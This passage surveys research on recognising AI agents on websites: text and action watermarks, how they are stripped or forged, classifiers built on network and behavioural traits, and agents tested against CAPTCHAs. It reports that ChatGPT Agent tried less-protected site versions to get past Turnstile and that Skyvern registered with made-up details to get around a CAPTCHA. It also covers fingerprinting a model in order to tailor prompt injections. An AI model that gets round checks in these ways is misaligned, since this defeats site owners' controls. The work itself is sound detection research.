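The provider and the moderator derive the same key with a method called Diffie–Hellman. Both know the numbers 23 and 5, and each step keeps only the remainder after division by 23. If the provider's private key is 6, its public key is 5⁶, which leaves 8. If the moderator's private key is 15, its public key is 5¹⁵, which leaves 19. The provider computes 19⁶ and the moderator computes 8¹⁵, and both get 2. Someone who sees only the 8 and the 19 has to work out a private key to find the 2, which is easy with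 small numbers but impractical with the ones used in real systems. Brimhall and colleagues use a version based on elliptic curves, which provides the same security with shorter keys.

Steganography is the hiding of a message inside innocent text. A language model picks its words using random numbers. If the hidden bits look random, software can use them instead, and the text is as natural as the model's usual output. Brimhall and colleagues claim that nobody without the keys can distinguish either the moderator's message or the marked reply from ordinary text. Mara's operator therefore cannot tell which conversations are tests. Only the moderator and the provider can check the reply, so the operator has no detector for testing ways to evade detection.

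The provider's software reads the hidden key, and the model answers the question about the weekend as usual. The scheme differs from prompt injection because the key does not instruct the model to do anything.

A standard elliptic-curve public key has about 256 bits. If each word carried one bit, the moderator would have to write about 256 words before the provider could recover the key, which is a lot for a dating site. To make the scheme more efficient, Brimhall and colleagues introduce what they call steganographic synchronization codes. Codes of this general kind help a receiver find where a hidden message begins. A second version uses a secret that the examiner and provider already share. The message then does not have to carry a public key, but every examiner has to arrange the secret with the provider beforehand. Brimhall and colleagues also sketch a version based on broadcast encryption,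 which lets several recipients read one message and would suit a moderator who does not know which company's model is answering. They report that their experiments support the theory.

Brimhall and colleagues say that the scheme "sidesteps" the impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues because both the prompt and the reply look natural. An operator who cannot tell when a test is under way does not know which replies to clean. Removal then takes more work, but it is still possible. The random-walk attack works on any text, marked or not, so an operator could apply it to every reply. The operator could also have a second model reword each incoming message before the main model reads it, which would probably destroy the hidden key.

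The larger difficulty is that the provider has to cooperate. It would need to check incoming prompts for hidden keys and mark replies that its paying customers might prefer unmarked. If Mara runs on a model on the operator's own computer, no provider handles the prompt, so nobody extracts the key and the reply carries no mark.

*In-Context Watermarks for Large Language Models*, published in 2026, avoids the need for cooperation by putting the watermark in the prompt as an instruction. In the paper's example, academic reviewers secretly have a chatbot write their reviews, and the conference's organisers could hide an instruction in the manuscript that tells the model to write in a detectable pattern. This is a prompt injection used for a good purpose, so it fails if the model learns to ignore injections. Claude recognised and reported hackerbot-claw's hidden instructions, and the same reaction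 would have exposed the organisers' test.

### Watermarks in an agent's choice of actions

Some researchers put the watermark in what an agent does, which could help when the agent writes very little. *Agent Guide* (2025) separates an agent's behaviour, such as deciding to share a post, from the concrete action, such as the words it adds when sharing. At each step, the agent assigns probabilities to a fixed list of behaviours. The method uses a secret key to select some of these behaviours and raises their probabilities. A detector counts how often the agent chose the selected behaviours and applies the same z-test as for a green list.

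Short samples are a problem here too. If half the behaviours are selected and the agent picks them 70% of the time, 20 decisions give z ≈ 1.8, and reaching z = 4 takes 100 decisions. *Agent Guide* reports reliable detection with few false positives for agents with varied profiles.

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentMark* that the bias can also affect how well an agent does its job, because small distortions in its decisions can add up over a long task. Their method leaves the probabilities of the agent's choices unchanged. Suppose an agent gives "search the web" a probability of 50%, and "read a saved file" and "ask the user" 25% each. The software chooses among them in those proportions, but replaces the usual random number with one that encodes part of an identifier. Someone with the key can later recover the identifier from the sequence of choices. Huang and colleagues report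 that the agent remains as useful as before.

The drawback is that a longer sample is needed. A choice with those probabilities can carry at most 1.5 bits on average, so a 32-bit identifier needs at least 22 such decisions. When the agent's next step has a 99% probability, the limit is about 0.08 bits, and the identifier would need around 400 decisions. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts *Agent Guide*, which leaves a simple excess of certain behaviours, with *AgentMark*, which spreads its evidence over the whole sequence and needs a more complicated decoder.

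Other methods hide the mark elsewhere in an agent's run. *LoRo-Mark* (2026) describes one that adds decoy actions when a secret trigger appears, and another that steers each user's agent towards particular sequences of tools when several would achieve the same result.

Most of these methods are mainly meant to help a developer prove that someone copied its agent, and they are less suited to helping a website recognise a visitor. The website would see the clicks on its own pages but not the agent's decision to search the web or read a saved file, and it would usually see too few choices to detect a watermark. *AgentMark* works with models that the developer can reach only through an API, because the developer's software makes the final choice. For the same reason, a developer who wants its agent to go unrecognised can leave the watermark out. Agents also differ from scripts in unintended ways,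 such as their timing, and a website can look for these without anyone's help.

Such a detector could also mistake a scripted bot for a marked agent. If the key always selects sharing, a script that only shares posts will match it every time. Counting repeated behaviour only once would help here too.

### Tags that anyone can copy or delete

The simplest mark is a label, such as the name in a request's User-Agent header, a comment in a program saying that an AI wrote it, or a note on a social media profile. Labels take almost no effort to add and cause few false alarms among honest operators. But anyone can delete or copy one, and according to the blog Low Entropy, it has become easier for bots to impersonate more reputable ones.

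A hidden label is only slightly harder to remove. Unicode, the standard set of characters for computer text, includes invisible characters that software can use to hide a message between the visible letters. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) tested whether six language models would notice such messages. All six noticed the mark left by one tool, StegCloak, but the mark left by another, Innamark, was harder to spot. None could read the full message from the text alone, though GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes could when they were also given the tool's source code. Removing the message doesn't require reading it, because a short script can delete every invisible character.

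Anthropic uses an industry standard called C2PA to attach a digitally signed label to images and other files that Claude produces. The signature does not stop anyone from removing the label, and OpenAI warns that such information can also disappear when someone uploads, converts or edits a file.

| Mark | How someone can remove it | How someone can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| User-Agent name or comment | Delete or change it | Type it |
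| Invisible characters | Delete them | Copy them |
| Signed file label | Take a screenshot or convert the file | Have the AI service process an existing file |
| Text watermark | Rewrite the text | Copy marked text |
| Interactive watermark | Reword the examiner's message or the reply | Pass the examiner's message to the model |

A watermark in code is harder to remove than a comment because it is part of the program. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) proposes one that identifies the model that wrote a program. The design allows for users renaming variables, reformatting the code and reorganising it. A school, employer or court would send the program to a detection service, which tries each provider's secret key in turn. Each key takes about 40 milliseconds to check, so checking all the major providers would take less than a second.

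Even a perfect code watermark could not separate agents from scripts, because it would also mark a Playwright script that a model wrote but that now runs without a model.

### Copied and forged watermarks

Ordinary text has the same problem. A scripted bot can post reviews from a file that Claude wrote last month, and every review will carry a genuine watermark. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point. A translation by Claude carries the watermark even when a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. When Claude only lightly proofreads a text, it usually contributes too few words for the watermark to be detected.

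A watermark in hackerbot-claw's messages to Datadog would have shown that a model wrote them, but a person could still have asked a chatbot for the text and pasted it in.

An interactive watermark provides better evidence because each test uses a new key. Text a model wrote before the test cannot match that key, so a marked reply shows that the examiner's message reached the model. The moderator still could not rule out that a person pasted the question into a chatbot and sent back the answer.

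A forger may also try to produce new text that passes the test. If the watermark's rules are public, as they can be with a green list, anyone can choose green words by hand. A secret key makes this harder, but users can still learn something about the watermark by asking a model the same thing many times. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024) found that all the watermarks then available produced a consistent bias in repeated answers under the same key. Its method compares answers to carefully chosen prompts to reveal whether a model is marked, which is a first step towards removing or imitating the mark. As a defence, the paper proposes switching at random between several keys, with the detector trying them all. The European Commission (2026) included the difficulty of learning and forging a mark among the criteria in its study of text-marking techniques.

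A forged mark could discredit a real person by making their posts look like a model's. Platforms therefore shouldn't ban an account because of one positive result, even when the test's false-alarm rate is tiny, because that rate includes accidental matches but not forgeries.

### What a missing watermark means

An operator who wants unmarked text can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The watermarks described above are all added while the software chooses words, so an operator who runs that software on their own computer can switch the watermark off or never install it. Liu and colleagues identify open-source models as a challenge even for watermarks built into the model itself.

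Text from a marked model can also test negative because it is short, predictable, edited or translated by another model. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that a missing mark does not mean a person wrote the text. A missing mark also does not mean that a script posted the text.

For example, suppose 1,000 accounts on a forum have each posted a 200-token review, and 100 of the accounts are AI agents. Half of the agents use a model that marks its output, and nobody else has posted text from such a model. If the detector catches 80% of the marked reviews, as in OpenAI's tests, it flags 40 accounts, almost certainly all agents. The other 960 accounts include 60 agents. A positive result therefore raises the probability that an account is an agent from 10% to nearly 100%, while a negative result lowers it only to about 6%.

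## Controlled experiments on telling agents, scripts and people apart

An operator can leave out signatures and watermarks, but its software still has to load pages and fill in forms, and a website can record how it does so. In 2026 four research groups tested how well visitors can be identified from these records. They recorded visits by software and people whose identity they already knew, trained a classifier (a program that learns patterns from labelled examples) on part of the data, and used the rest to check how often it identified the visitor correctly.

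### What a website can record

A website first receives a visitor's IP address. It can look up which network owns the address, whether that network serves homes or data centres, and whether a reputation service lists the address for abuse. An agent on a customer's laptop uses the customer's home connection, so the address does not help the site recognise the agent.

Next, the visitor's software opens an encrypted connection using the TLS protocol. It first lists the encryption methods and options it supports, and a site can compute the JA4 value from this list. Fayolle and colleagues found 21 different JA4 values in their experiment. One program can have several values, because the list changes when a browser resumes an earlier connection or switches to QUIC, a newer way of carrying web traffic.

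Each request then arrives with headers, which include the visitor's preferred language and the kind of file requested. Software that imitates a browser can get these wrong. For example, it might request a picture embedded in a page but label the request as coming from no page, which is a contradiction. Kang and colleagues found contradictions of this general kind in 89% of the requests from Browser Use, an open-source agent.

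Once the page has loaded, its JavaScript can read details such as the browser's screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. It can also check `navigator.webdriver`, a setting that automation frameworks normally switch on to show that a program controls the browser. Plain web clients do not run JavaScript, so a site gets none of this information from them.

Behavioural data takes longest to collect because the visitor has to act first. The page's JavaScript can record the time of each key press, scroll, click and pointer movement to within about a millisecond.

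A trait is useful for recognising a tool if the tool nearly always has it and other tools rarely do. Fayolle and colleagues combined both conditions in a score for each value of a trait:

score = P(value | this tool) × (1 − P(value | other tools))

ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels, and no other tool did, so that value scores 1. Claude for Chrome's most common JA4 value appeared in 60% of its visits but also in roughly 12% of all other visits, so it scores 0.60 × 0.88, or about 0.53.

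### The four experiments

Fayolle and colleagues built a simple website with a large clock and a short form, and ran ten versions of it with different bot defences. They sent 12 tools to it between 28 January and 24 February 2026: three plain web clients, three browser automation frameworks and six AI agents. They also made 40 visits by hand, on the same two Linux machines that ran the local tools. In all, they matched 1,383 visits to complete records. Their classifier used network and browser traits but not behaviour. They excluded the plain web clients from its data, which left 1,370 visits.

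Wang and colleagues used longer tasks. Each visitor booked a flight, shopped for keyboards and wrote a reply on a forum. Seven agents made 1,000 runs each, and 56 students contributed 546 runs on their own computers. The researchers computed 418 browser traits and 50 behavioural traits for each run, then trained classifiers on each set separately and on both together.

Kang and colleagues designed seven short pages to reveal differences in how agents read a page. One had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Another had a quiz whose answers had hidden labels that did not match the visible text. Six agents and three web crawlers made 30 runs each, and 30 people made one run each. The researchers classified the visits with a group of 200 decision trees. Each tree sorts visits through a series of questions about their traits, such as whether the visitor pressed any keys,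 and the classifier combines the trees' results.

In the fourth experiment, *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a site could identify the model behind an agent from only the agent's actions and their timing. The researchers gave 14 models the same harness and had each do 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. They recorded the agents with code added to the pages as the agents' browsers loaded them. They included no people or scripts, because they assumed the site had already recognised the visitor as an agent.

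| Study | Visitors in the classifier | Scripted software | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | Six agents, three frameworks, people (40 visits) | Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer | Accuracy 0.596 from IP, 0.454 from TLS, 0.931 from browser traits, 0.993 from all |
| Wang and colleagues | Seven agents, 56 students | None | F1 0.822 from browser traits, 0.999 from behaviour, 1.000 from both |
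| Kang and colleagues | Six agents, 30 people, three crawlers | Crawlers, on network traits and timing only | Accuracy 0.857 from request timing, 0.767 from TLS, 0.820 from headers, 1.000 from behaviour |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models | None | F1 up to 0.96 for one model in one harness, near chance in a different harness, 0.74–0.81 with both in training |

With more than two kinds of visitor, researchers usually calculate F1 for each kind and average the scores. The rows are not a ranking, because the classifiers had to choose between different sets of categories. With 14 equally common models, for example, a random guess is right about 7% of the time.

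### Network traits

Given only a visit's IP address and network, Fayolle and colleagues' classifier named the right tool 59.6% of the time. It did better with agents that run in the cloud than with local ones, which all used the researchers' own connections. ChatGPT Agent's visits all came from one network. The cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern used 35 and 34 networks, because both companies route their traffic through home connections. Blocking data centres would therefore have missed nearly all of their visits.

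The classifier scored 45.4% using TLS alone. An agent that drives the Chrome installed on someone's computer opens connections the same way Chrome does for its owner, so the two often shared a JA4 value. ChatGPT Agent had a JA4 value that no other tool used, and the classifier recognised it every time. Using IP and TLS together, the classifier scored 80.6%. It sorted the cloud agents perfectly but still confused the local tools.

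Kang and colleagues found a similar split. Using TLS traits alone, their classifier achieved an F1 of 0.98 for Browser Use and Skyvern but 0.00 for Gemini, meaning it labelled no Gemini runs correctly. Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT had almost identical network traits, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the three may share infrastructure. A simpler explanation for Claude and Gemini is that the matching traits may have come from the researchers' own setup, since Anthropic and Google offer computer-use models for which the developer normally supplies the browser.

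The crawlers also raise the average network scores. They use older connection methods than browsers do, and the classifier recognised them almost perfectly. Without them, the average F1 falls from 0.74 to about 0.64 for TLS and from 0.79 to about 0.70 for headers.

Even so, network traits are the main evidence available at the start of a visit. After three requests, Kang and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of just over 60% using all its traits. A site that wants to keep its content from agents would have to decide at about that point or, as Kang and colleagues propose, show a less valuable page first. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the score from browser and behavioural traits stopped improving after about one minute of activity, and the score from behaviour alone after about three minutes. Most agents had finished by then, so a site relying only on behaviour could identify an agent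 too late to stop a booking.

### Why the studies disagree about browser traits

Fayolle and colleagues achieved 93.1% accuracy using browser traits, while Wang and colleagues achieved an F1 of 0.82 and concluded that browser traits are not enough. Their findings differ largely because they used different computers and grouped visitors differently.

Wang and colleagues ran their local agents on the same three computers. On the MacBook, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all reported the laptop's real screen and processor, and all three had the same browser fingerprint. The classifier labelled that fingerprint as Atlas because Atlas ran only on the MacBook and so produced it most often. As a result, it mislabelled every MacBook run of the other two agents. A better classifier could not have told the three apart on the MacBook, because their fingerprints were identical.

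The students used their own computers, so no student shared a fingerprint with an agent. Adding the students to the data raised F1 from 0.80 to 0.82. Wang and colleagues warn that agents and people may well share fingerprints in practice. For example, a customer who books some flights and lets Claude book others uses the same laptop for both.

Fayolle and colleagues also ran several tools on shared machines, but their tools had more distinctive settings. Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer could be identified through `navigator.webdriver`. Crawl4AI, a crawler that uses a language model, sent a User-Agent that did not match the browser version its JavaScript reported. The tools also returned different results when a page checked its permissions, such as whether it could show notifications.

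The classifier had real trouble only in telling Browser Use's normal cloud mode from its "stealth" mode, which is meant to hide automation. Most website owners would not care about that distinction. The two modes reported similar cloud machines, but 98% of stealth visits came from data-centre addresses, compared with 2% of normal cloud visits. This is probably why adding the IP address raised accuracy to 99.3%.

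Some of the traits could also reflect where and when the researchers ran each tool. The classifier received the IP address, and the two Linux machines operated from four locations. If the researchers ran one tool mostly from one location, the address could identify that tool in their data but not elsewhere. The browser traits included battery state, network connection and storage in use, which could similarly identify a particular test session. Fayolle and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalise to other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

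The problem is smaller for agents that run only in their vendor's cloud than for agents that run on customers' laptops, where learning to recognise the machine doesn't help a classifier recognise the agent. Both research groups found that ChatGPT Agent had a screen size of 1280 × 960 and 13 processor cores, an unusual number. Every customer's agent ran on OpenAI's machines, so a classifier that recognised those machines also recognised the agent, at least until OpenAI changed them.

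### Typing, scrolling and the pointer

Behaviour separated visitors far better. In Wang and colleagues' experiment it gave an F1 of 0.999, and typing was one of the main reasons.

| Visitor | How it entered text | Average gap between keys | Average time a key was down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Typed | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | Typed short texts and the last 20 characters of longer ones | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
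| Browser Use | Typed | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
| Manus | Typed | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Claude for Chrome | Set the field's contents directly, but typed when told to | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pasted with Ctrl+V | None | 66.6 ms |
| Atlas and Comet | Triggered a paste by program | None | Comet 3.0 ms on Windows, while selecting old text |

At Browser Use's typing speed, an agent would enter "San Francisco" in about a fifth of a second. The students needed one to three seconds at their average speeds, and their rhythm was much less even. They also often pressed one key before releasing the previous one.

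Smaller habits helped distinguish the agents from one another. ChatGPT Agent used Ctrl+V even when it reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V. Skyvern repeatedly typed text, deleted it and typed something equivalent, possibly because the model produced several versions. Browser Use clears each field before filling it, so it triggered about twice as many "change" events on the flight form as other agents did.

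The timings depend on the browser as well as the agent. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds between keys and holds each key for 1 millisecond, but the site measured a gap of 5.3 milliseconds and a hold of 10.2 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues think the browser queued the key presses and processed them in bursts. A slower or busier computer might therefore give different values for the same agent.

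The agents also scrolled differently from the students, moving the page in jumps rather than smoothly. Some agents, such as Skyvern and Manus, often jumped straight to the same positions, which suggests they read the DOM. Others went down the page in several short steps, which suggests they worked from screenshots. A simple rule based on scrolling distance would still fail, because ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students on average.

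Agents and students differed most clearly in how their pointers moved. A student's pointer drew a continuous path across the page, while an agent's produced only one movement event, at the place where the agent was about to click.

None of these traits is unique to software. People on phones have no mouse pointer, password managers fill in fields without key presses, and many disabled people navigate by keyboard or screen reader. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, all undergraduates, represent a narrow range of users. A site that based its model of human behavior on them could block real customers who use computers differently.

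Kang and colleagues did even better with behavioural data, reaching 100% accuracy. Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT, whose network traffic had looked alike, differed in their key presses and pointer movements. Skyvern filled in fields without pressing keys. Only Browser Use and AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, clicked the button that appeared when the pointer was over the panel.

### The comparison with Cloudflare

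Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free bot protection. They turned on both of its controls for AI bots and had the seven agents do the same tasks. Only Manus failed to get through. Their own classifier recognised all seven, and they concluded that Cloudflare's detection was not fully effective in this setting.

The result is useful to a small site that relies on Cloudflare's free controls, since six of the seven agents could still use the site. It is less fair as a comparison of two detectors, because the researchers had trained their classifier on hundreds of runs by the same agents on the same site. Cloudflare had no such examples, and its controls mainly target crawlers and assistants that fetch pages for AI companies. The controls blocked some requests from Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI servers, but those companies' agents still completed their tasks.

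The comparison also measures detection by whether a visitor was blocked. Manus was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself. ChatGPT Agent was one of Cloudflare's first signed agents, and Fayolle and colleagues saw it send signature headers in early 2026. Cloudflare could have recognised it too and let it through. To compare the detectors properly, researchers would need Cloudflare's verdict on each visit, including visits by people so they could count false alarms.

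### Which model is choosing the actions

A site might want to know which model an agent uses in order to block it or study its traffic. Lugoloobi and colleagues worry more about attackers. Models differ in which prompt injections work on them, so the owner of a malicious page who recognises the model could try to hijack the agent with an injection that suits it, and show ordinary content to everyone else.

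The best F1 score was 96.1%, for ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite on one set of Wikipedia questions. The lowest was 45.4%, for GLM-4.6V-Flash on a set of shopping tasks. The average across all models and the four task sets was 75%, which is about ten times better than guessing but would still mislabel many visits.

It also takes a fairly long visit. The average was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100.

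The most useful clues were how long the agent waited before its first action, how long it paused between clicks and how much those pauses varied. These timings depend on the computer running the model as well as on the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran most of the open models on their own server and reached the proprietary ones through their makers' services. Seed-2.0-Lite was the only model they reached through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to model providers, so its distinctive timing may partly come from that route. But the route cannot explain all the results, because UI-TARS-1.5, which ran on the researchers' server alongside other models, reached 92.1% on one task set. Scores also stayed high when the researchers changed the software that served three of the open models. They did not test different processors or server locations.

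#### Changing the harness

The harness made a much larger difference. The main experiment used Midscene.js, which shows the model only screenshots, and a second used Browser Use, which also gives the model the page's text. A classifier trained on one harness and tested on the other did little better than chance. Training it on both brought F1 back up to between 0.74 and 0.81.

The same model therefore has a different fingerprint in each harness, which makes sense, because harnesses differ in what they show the model and how they carry out its choices. A site would need examples of every combination of model and harness it wanted to recognise. For 14 models and five harnesses, that would be 70 combinations, before counting updates to either. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that retraining takes only seconds once someone has collected the examples, but collecting them is the larger task.

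#### Agents that were not in the training data

A classifier normally assigns one of the labels it was trained on, so it labels a new agent as an old one. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from the training data and tested whether the classifier could flag that model as unknown instead.

The detector's AUROC is the probability that it gives a visit by the unknown model a higher "unfamiliar" score than a visit by a known model, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most results were above 0.60. The highest was 0.84, for GPT-5.4 on one task set, but the results for Seed-2.0-Lite were worse than chance on three of the four sets, at 0.47, 0.38 and 0.46.

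Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when it was in the training data, but one of the hardest to recognize as unfamiliar when it was not. These results are compatible because a classifier trained on examples of two similar models can learn the small differences between them, while one trained on only the first may label both as that model with high confidence.

The other three studies did not test unknown agents. Wang and colleagues say their classifier is not meant to recognise new agents as separate kinds. They expect some differences between agents and people to carry over to new agents, which is plausible for traits as basic as a pointer that jumps. But nobody measured how often a new agent would be classified as human, the mistake that would matter most to a site trying to keep agents out.

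### Reasons to discount the near-perfect scores

Scores of 99% and 100% are less certain than they look when few people took part. By a common rule of thumb, a test that makes no mistakes in n independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n. Kang and colleagues' classifier made no mistakes with 30 people, so it might still wrongly flag up to about 10% of people like them, or 1,000 of a site's 10,000 human visitors.

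Fayolle and colleagues tested on a fifth of their data at a time, which included about eight of the 40 human visits. They repeated the test with ten random divisions of the data, but all ten drew on the same 40 visits by the same few people on the same two machines. Wang and colleagues had many more human runs, but each student repeated every task. If the researchers divided the data run by run, most students had runs in both the training and the test data. Training on a student's typing and computer could then have improved the classifier's results on that student's other runs.

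#### The computer instead of the agent

Kang and colleagues found that the six agents' TLS traits divided them into two groups by which encryption method they listed first, but they think this difference reflects the host machine. Browser Use and Skyvern listed AES first, and the other four listed ChaCha20. Chromium changes this order depending on whether the processor has built-in support for AES, so the same agent might move to the other group on a different processor.

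The human visits had the same weakness, because all 30 participants used one of the researchers' laptops. This protected their privacy, but it meant that a classifier could identify a visit as human by recognising the laptop.

Kang and colleagues tested for this by removing traits that might reveal the source of a visit, such as JA4 values and the order of headers. The F1 score for identifying people from TLS traits fell from 0.97 to 0.84, so the laptop had helped to identify them. The average over all visitors fell less, from 0.744 to 0.711 for TLS and from 0.790 to 0.741 for headers. The score from all traits combined stayed at 1.000, but this is weaker reassurance than it seems, because behaviour alone already gave a perfect score and the researchers removed no behavioural traits.

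#### The test site instead of the agent

Behavioural traits can depend on the website. In all 30 of their runs, Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last part of Kang and colleagues' test, where a message appeared a few seconds after a click, while people did every part. Because the behavioural traits included which pages each visitor had opened, the classifier could have separated these four agents from people by that page alone, without using typing or pointer movements. This would not work on another website, which would not have that page.

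Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on two of their tasks and tested it on the third. Its F1 score using behaviour alone fell from 0.999 to 0.80 on the forum task, 0.74 on shopping and 0.63 on flight booking. Adding browser traits raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. But those traits came from the same computers in training and testing, so they may help much less with computers the classifier has never seen.

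Lugoloobi and colleagues likewise found that a classifier trained on one task transferred poorly, while one trained on several tasks from the same website did well. A large site could therefore build a good classifier from its own traffic if it had reliable labels. A small site that bought a classifier trained elsewhere would probably get lower scores than those in the table.

#### One name, several behaviours

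Two of the studies tested agents with the same names, but the agents behaved differently. Wang and colleagues' ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, while the ChatGPT agent in Kang and colleagues' experiment typed it character by character. Claude for Chrome normally set a field's contents directly, but Kang and colleagues' Claude agent, which used Anthropic's computer-use tool, pressed a key for each character. Skyvern typed up to 20 characters in one experiment and pressed no keys in the other.

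The two experiments used different versions, models and tasks, so both results could be correct. But a site that relied on one experiment's finding that ChatGPT pastes text would have missed the agent in the other. Kang and colleagues did not test their classifier on new versions of an agent, and they expect it would need regular updates.

### Agents compared with scripts

Most of this evidence is about differences between agents and people, or between different agents. Only the studies by Fayolle and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues included scripted software, and both made the comparison easier than it would often be in practice.

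The three crawlers Kang and colleagues tested, Scrapy, Heritrix and Nutch, did not run JavaScript or use the newer version of HTTP that browsers prefer. The classifier recognised them with an F1 of at least 0.98 from request timing, TLS or headers alone. A site could do nearly as well by checking whether the visitor runs JavaScript. Kang and colleagues claim 100% accuracy across agents, people and crawlers, but they report no crawler score for behaviour or for all traits combined, so the 100% figure covers only agents and people.

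Fayolle and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the script also drives a real browser. Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer made 100 visits each, and the classifier using all its traits separated them from agents almost perfectly, partly because the frameworks ran with their usual settings, including the `navigator.webdriver` flag. That flag shows that a program controls the browser, but not whether the program is following a script or a model. Developers of both scripts and agents can choose whether to leave it on.

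The classifier's categories also followed tool names. Fayolle and colleagues describe Crawl4AI, one of their six agents, as closer to a scripted bot than a full agent, and OpenClaw and Browser Use work through Playwright. The experiment therefore shows that a site can tell one standard setup from another, and that these setups often correspond to scripts or agents. If a fixed script ran in an agent's usual cloud browser, the browser traits would probably point to the agent.

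Behaviour might separate agents from scripts better, but none of the four studies tested this. The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Lugoloobi and colleagues included no scripts, Fayolle and colleagues recorded no behaviour, and Kang and colleagues' crawlers produced none that could be recorded. The traits that best distinguish agents from people are unlikely to help, since a Playwright script can also fill in a field instantly and click without tracing a cursor path. Pauses between actions are more promising. Kang and colleagues observed long ones in AutoGen and attributed them to the model call before each action. A simple script makes no such calls and doesn't need to pause, although its author can add delays.

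A fairer experiment would run the agent and the script in the same browser on the same computer. The agent would book flights, and the script would replay the agent's recorded clicks and key presses, first at full speed and then with the original pauses. The fast version should be easy to recognise from its timing. None of the methods tested here would distinguish the version with the original pauses from the agent, as long as the page stayed the same. If the site redesigned its form, as in the Oslo example, only the agent could adapt. To tell a careful script from an agent, a site may therefore have to change something and see how the visitor responds.

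## Experiments on evading identification

A site can test how a visitor responds to a change by adding a barrier such as a CAPTCHA. Fayolle and colleagues put defences on nine of the ten versions of their test site. They counted a visit as a success only if the visitor got past the defence and submitted the form with a code the page had just generated.

### Results for the nine defences

The experiments covered the six AI agents in 16 set-ups, which differed in the model, the use of stealth settings, or whether the agent ran locally or in the cloud.

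| Defence | What it does | Plain web clients that passed | Automation frameworks that passed | Agent set-ups that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Asks bots to stay away | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 16 of 16 |
| User-Agent filter | Blocks names on a list | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 16 of 16 |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Scores visitors without a puzzle | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 10 of 16 |
| Prosopo | Shows a CAPTCHA that needs a click | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 16 |
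| Anubis | Makes the browser do a calculation | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 16 of 16 |
| Turnstile | Checks the browser and may show a challenge | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 14 of 16 |
| Cloudflare's free bot controls | Block suspicious traffic and known AI crawlers | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 13 of 16 |
| robots.txt, filter, Prosopo and Anubis | Combination | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 16 |
| robots.txt, filter, Turnstile and Cloudflare's controls | Combination | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 10 of 16 |

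OpenClaw passed all nine with both models tested, and Claude for Chrome passed them with Sonnet 4.5. Both agents used an ordinary copy of Chrome on the researchers' own machines.

Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer passed reCAPTCHA v3 and Anubis, which require little more than a real browser. They failed Prosopo and Turnstile because their scripts contained no steps for handling a challenge. A bot's author could add such steps or pay a CAPTCHA farm, so this failure doesn't apply to all scripts.

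Some defences depend on the visitor's cooperation. Scrapy stopped at robots.txt because it obeys the file by default, while cURL and wget never requested it. All three passed Cloudflare's free controls under their own names. Fayolle and colleagues think this is because the controls block only traffic from known data centres, and the tests came from university addresses.

Combining defences helped less than their number suggests. The combination that included Prosopo stopped exactly the same tools as Prosopo alone. One cloud set-up of Browser Use passed all four defences separately but failed against the combination that included Turnstile, so the outcome may vary from one visit to the next.

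The researchers also passed every defence by hand, but an average of four visits to each version is too few to estimate how often a defence would block a real customer.

### What agents did when they got stuck

Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, citing safety guidelines against bypassing checks for humans, and Fayolle and colleagues counted these attempts as blocked. With Opus 4.5, it found the right place to click but failed to click it. They call Opus 4.5 the less capable model, although Anthropic markets Opus as its stronger line, so capability may not explain the difference.

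When the ordinary prompt failed, the researchers used one that allowed outside solvers and other workarounds. It did not raise the overall success rate.

A few agents improvised. Skyvern sometimes reloaded the page repeatedly, or went to Prosopo's website and tried to open an account with made-up details. ChatGPT Agent, stuck at Turnstile, visited other versions of the test site and clicked buttons there, as if to get access through a less protected one.

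How a visitor responds to a CAPTCHA is better evidence of an AI agent than whether it passes. Turnstile stopped all three frameworks and let most of the agents through, but it also stopped ChatGPT Agent, and a person would pass it too. A fixed script would not try to open an account with the CAPTCHA's maker unless its author had planned for that. However, a site owner would see only what the visitor did on the owner's own pages.

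### Passing a barrier and escaping recognition

OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome got past every defence, but the classifier that Fayolle and colleagues trained on network and browser traits still recognised both almost perfectly. It could also identify all the other tools they classified.

A barrier tests a narrow condition, such as whether the visitor can complete a calculation or click in the right place, and admits any visitor that meets it, regardless of its other traits. A classifier compares many traits, such as screen size, permissions and JA4 value, with examples of known tools. Passing the barrier does not change those traits.

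A site may still not admit an agent that identifies itself. ChatGPT Agent identified itself with signed requests, but Turnstile left it waiting indefinitely. Fayolle and colleagues suspect that some of the agent's HTTP headers prevented a quick verification.

The classifier had learned from labelled visits by the same tools, so a site without such examples might not recognise them.

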